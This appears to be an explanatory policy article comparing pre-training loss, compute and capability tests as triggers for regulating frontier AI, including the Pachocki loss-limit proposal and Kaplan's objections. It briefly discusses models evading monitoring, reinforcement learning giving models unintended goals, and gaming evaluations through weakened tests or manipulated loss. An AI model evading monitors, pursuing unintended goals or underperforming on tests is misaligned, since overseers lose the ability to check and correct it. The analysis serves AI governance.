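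Outside checks also depend on access. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish the main conclusions about risk from its October assessment and say which ones relied on secret material. A regulator with legal powers could see more than the public, but it would still need staff who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Compute is easier to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

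### A limit on pre-training loss

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" based on pre-training loss (log-perplexity) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

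Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). At the recent, much faster pace that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Pachocki's essay didn't set a first limit or a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

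The proposal is for an industry standard, but a law could use the same measure by covering any model with a loss below 0.70 on a text collection that a regulator keeps secret. Developers can track the loss during pre-training. Unlike compute, the loss also reflects better pre-training methods, which is why a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a much better guide for pacing than compute alone.

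Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan used OpenAI's own loss figures and Anthropic's version of the capability index, which Faisal (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
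| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. These examples favor the argument because they come from a period when OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved. Loss probably tracks capability better over the whole range from GPT-3.5 to the latest models, as compute does. But a legal limit has to separate neighboring models, and the link is weak among those.

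Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily worsen the loss on purpose without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains one. A developer could make the change harder to catch by having the model give an absurdly low probability to just one token in 500. If each of those tokens added 50 to the total loss, the average loss per token would rise from 0.70 to 0.80.

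Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would usually catch the egregious cases. But if a developer really does train its model to do something other than predict the next token, it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses are 0.77 and 0.63, and a rule against models with losses below 0.70 would stop only the second. A regulator could probably fix this by dividing total loss by the number of words and using the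 same text for every model.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models goals that people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This objection is more speculative than the other two, because flaws in some environments don't show that a developer with a limit on pre-training would build a more dangerous model overall. But developers would have a real incentive to shift toward reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a better AI researcher than any human.

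They also warn that under any limit on finished models, developers would keep discovering better methods, and capability could jump when someone lifted the limit, broke it or stole the methods. They still support the proposal, because a delay would be useful and the industry could improve the standard later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap compute.

Kaplan would still have developers publish their loss, but would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access similar to what its internal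 risk teams have. Kaplan links the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

This would be a better basis for a limit than loss alone, because training a model like o3 with reinforcement learning would not be enough to exempt it. But it would be harder to turn into law. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to read the evidence on AI-led research, a court would struggle to decide whether a company had crossed a limit based on it.

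### Compute and capability side by side

| Measure | Closeness to harm | When the figure is available | Cost | Ease of checking | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Distant | Roughly, before training | Very low | Fairly easy with data center records | Hard without misreporting or weakening the model, except near the threshold |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Closest | After training, with early signs during it | High | Hard; needs access and expertise | Fairly easy through weak elicitation |
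| Capability index | Moderate | After training | Moderate | Easy for released models, hard for internal ones | Fairly easy before release |
| Time horizon | Moderate; closer for hacking | After training | High, because skilled people have to do the tasks first | Similar to the index | Similar to the index |
| Pre-training loss | Distant | During pre-training | Low | Needs the pre-trained model and a common text collection | Very easy |

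Capability measures are easiest to game before release, when a company can get a low score by testing its own model half-heartedly. After release, customers and researchers can run the benchmarks themselves, and a deliberately weakened model would not sell for much.

### Which threshold for which duty

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using compute to pick out models for scrutiny and capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures. They would use risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe the harm may be, to help set the capability thresholds.

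Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable if a plant gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

The risk from AI is hard to estimate. Suppose a regulator will accept an extra 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. If 100 groups attempt one each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, a model reaches the limit when it doubles their chances. If only ten groups try, it would have to raise their chances elevenfold. The right capability threshold therefore depends heavily on how many groups will try, which nobody knows. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now but not determine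 them, partly because they also worry that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates.

Some researchers would drop compute from the rules altogether, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs has strengthened their case. But if a rule requires testing only for models with high test scores, regulators need another way to decide which models to test. They can test every model, rely on developers to come forward, or start with a filter that is easy to measure, such as compute or company spending.

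The evidence favors compute or spending as the trigger for duties that start before or during training, such as notifying the regulator, guarding the model against theft and preparing secure tests, because no capability result exists at that stage. The case for compute alone is weaker for choosing which finished models need thorough tests. A sensible rule would add the capability index as an alternative trigger for released models, so that the rule covers a high-scoring model even if its training run was small. This would have been a good way to catch DeepSeek's R1, but it would not help with a model that a company uses only internally.

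Capability tests are the better trigger for expensive duties, such as strong safeguards or a delayed release. At the start of the worked example, more than a third of the models covered by the compute threshold are harmless, and delaying them would waste a lot of money. The law would have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. For example, the interval around Gemini 3 Pro's score includes a trigger of 155, so the model would need safeguards if the law required them unless the whole interval was below the trigger, but not if it required them only when the whole interval was above it.
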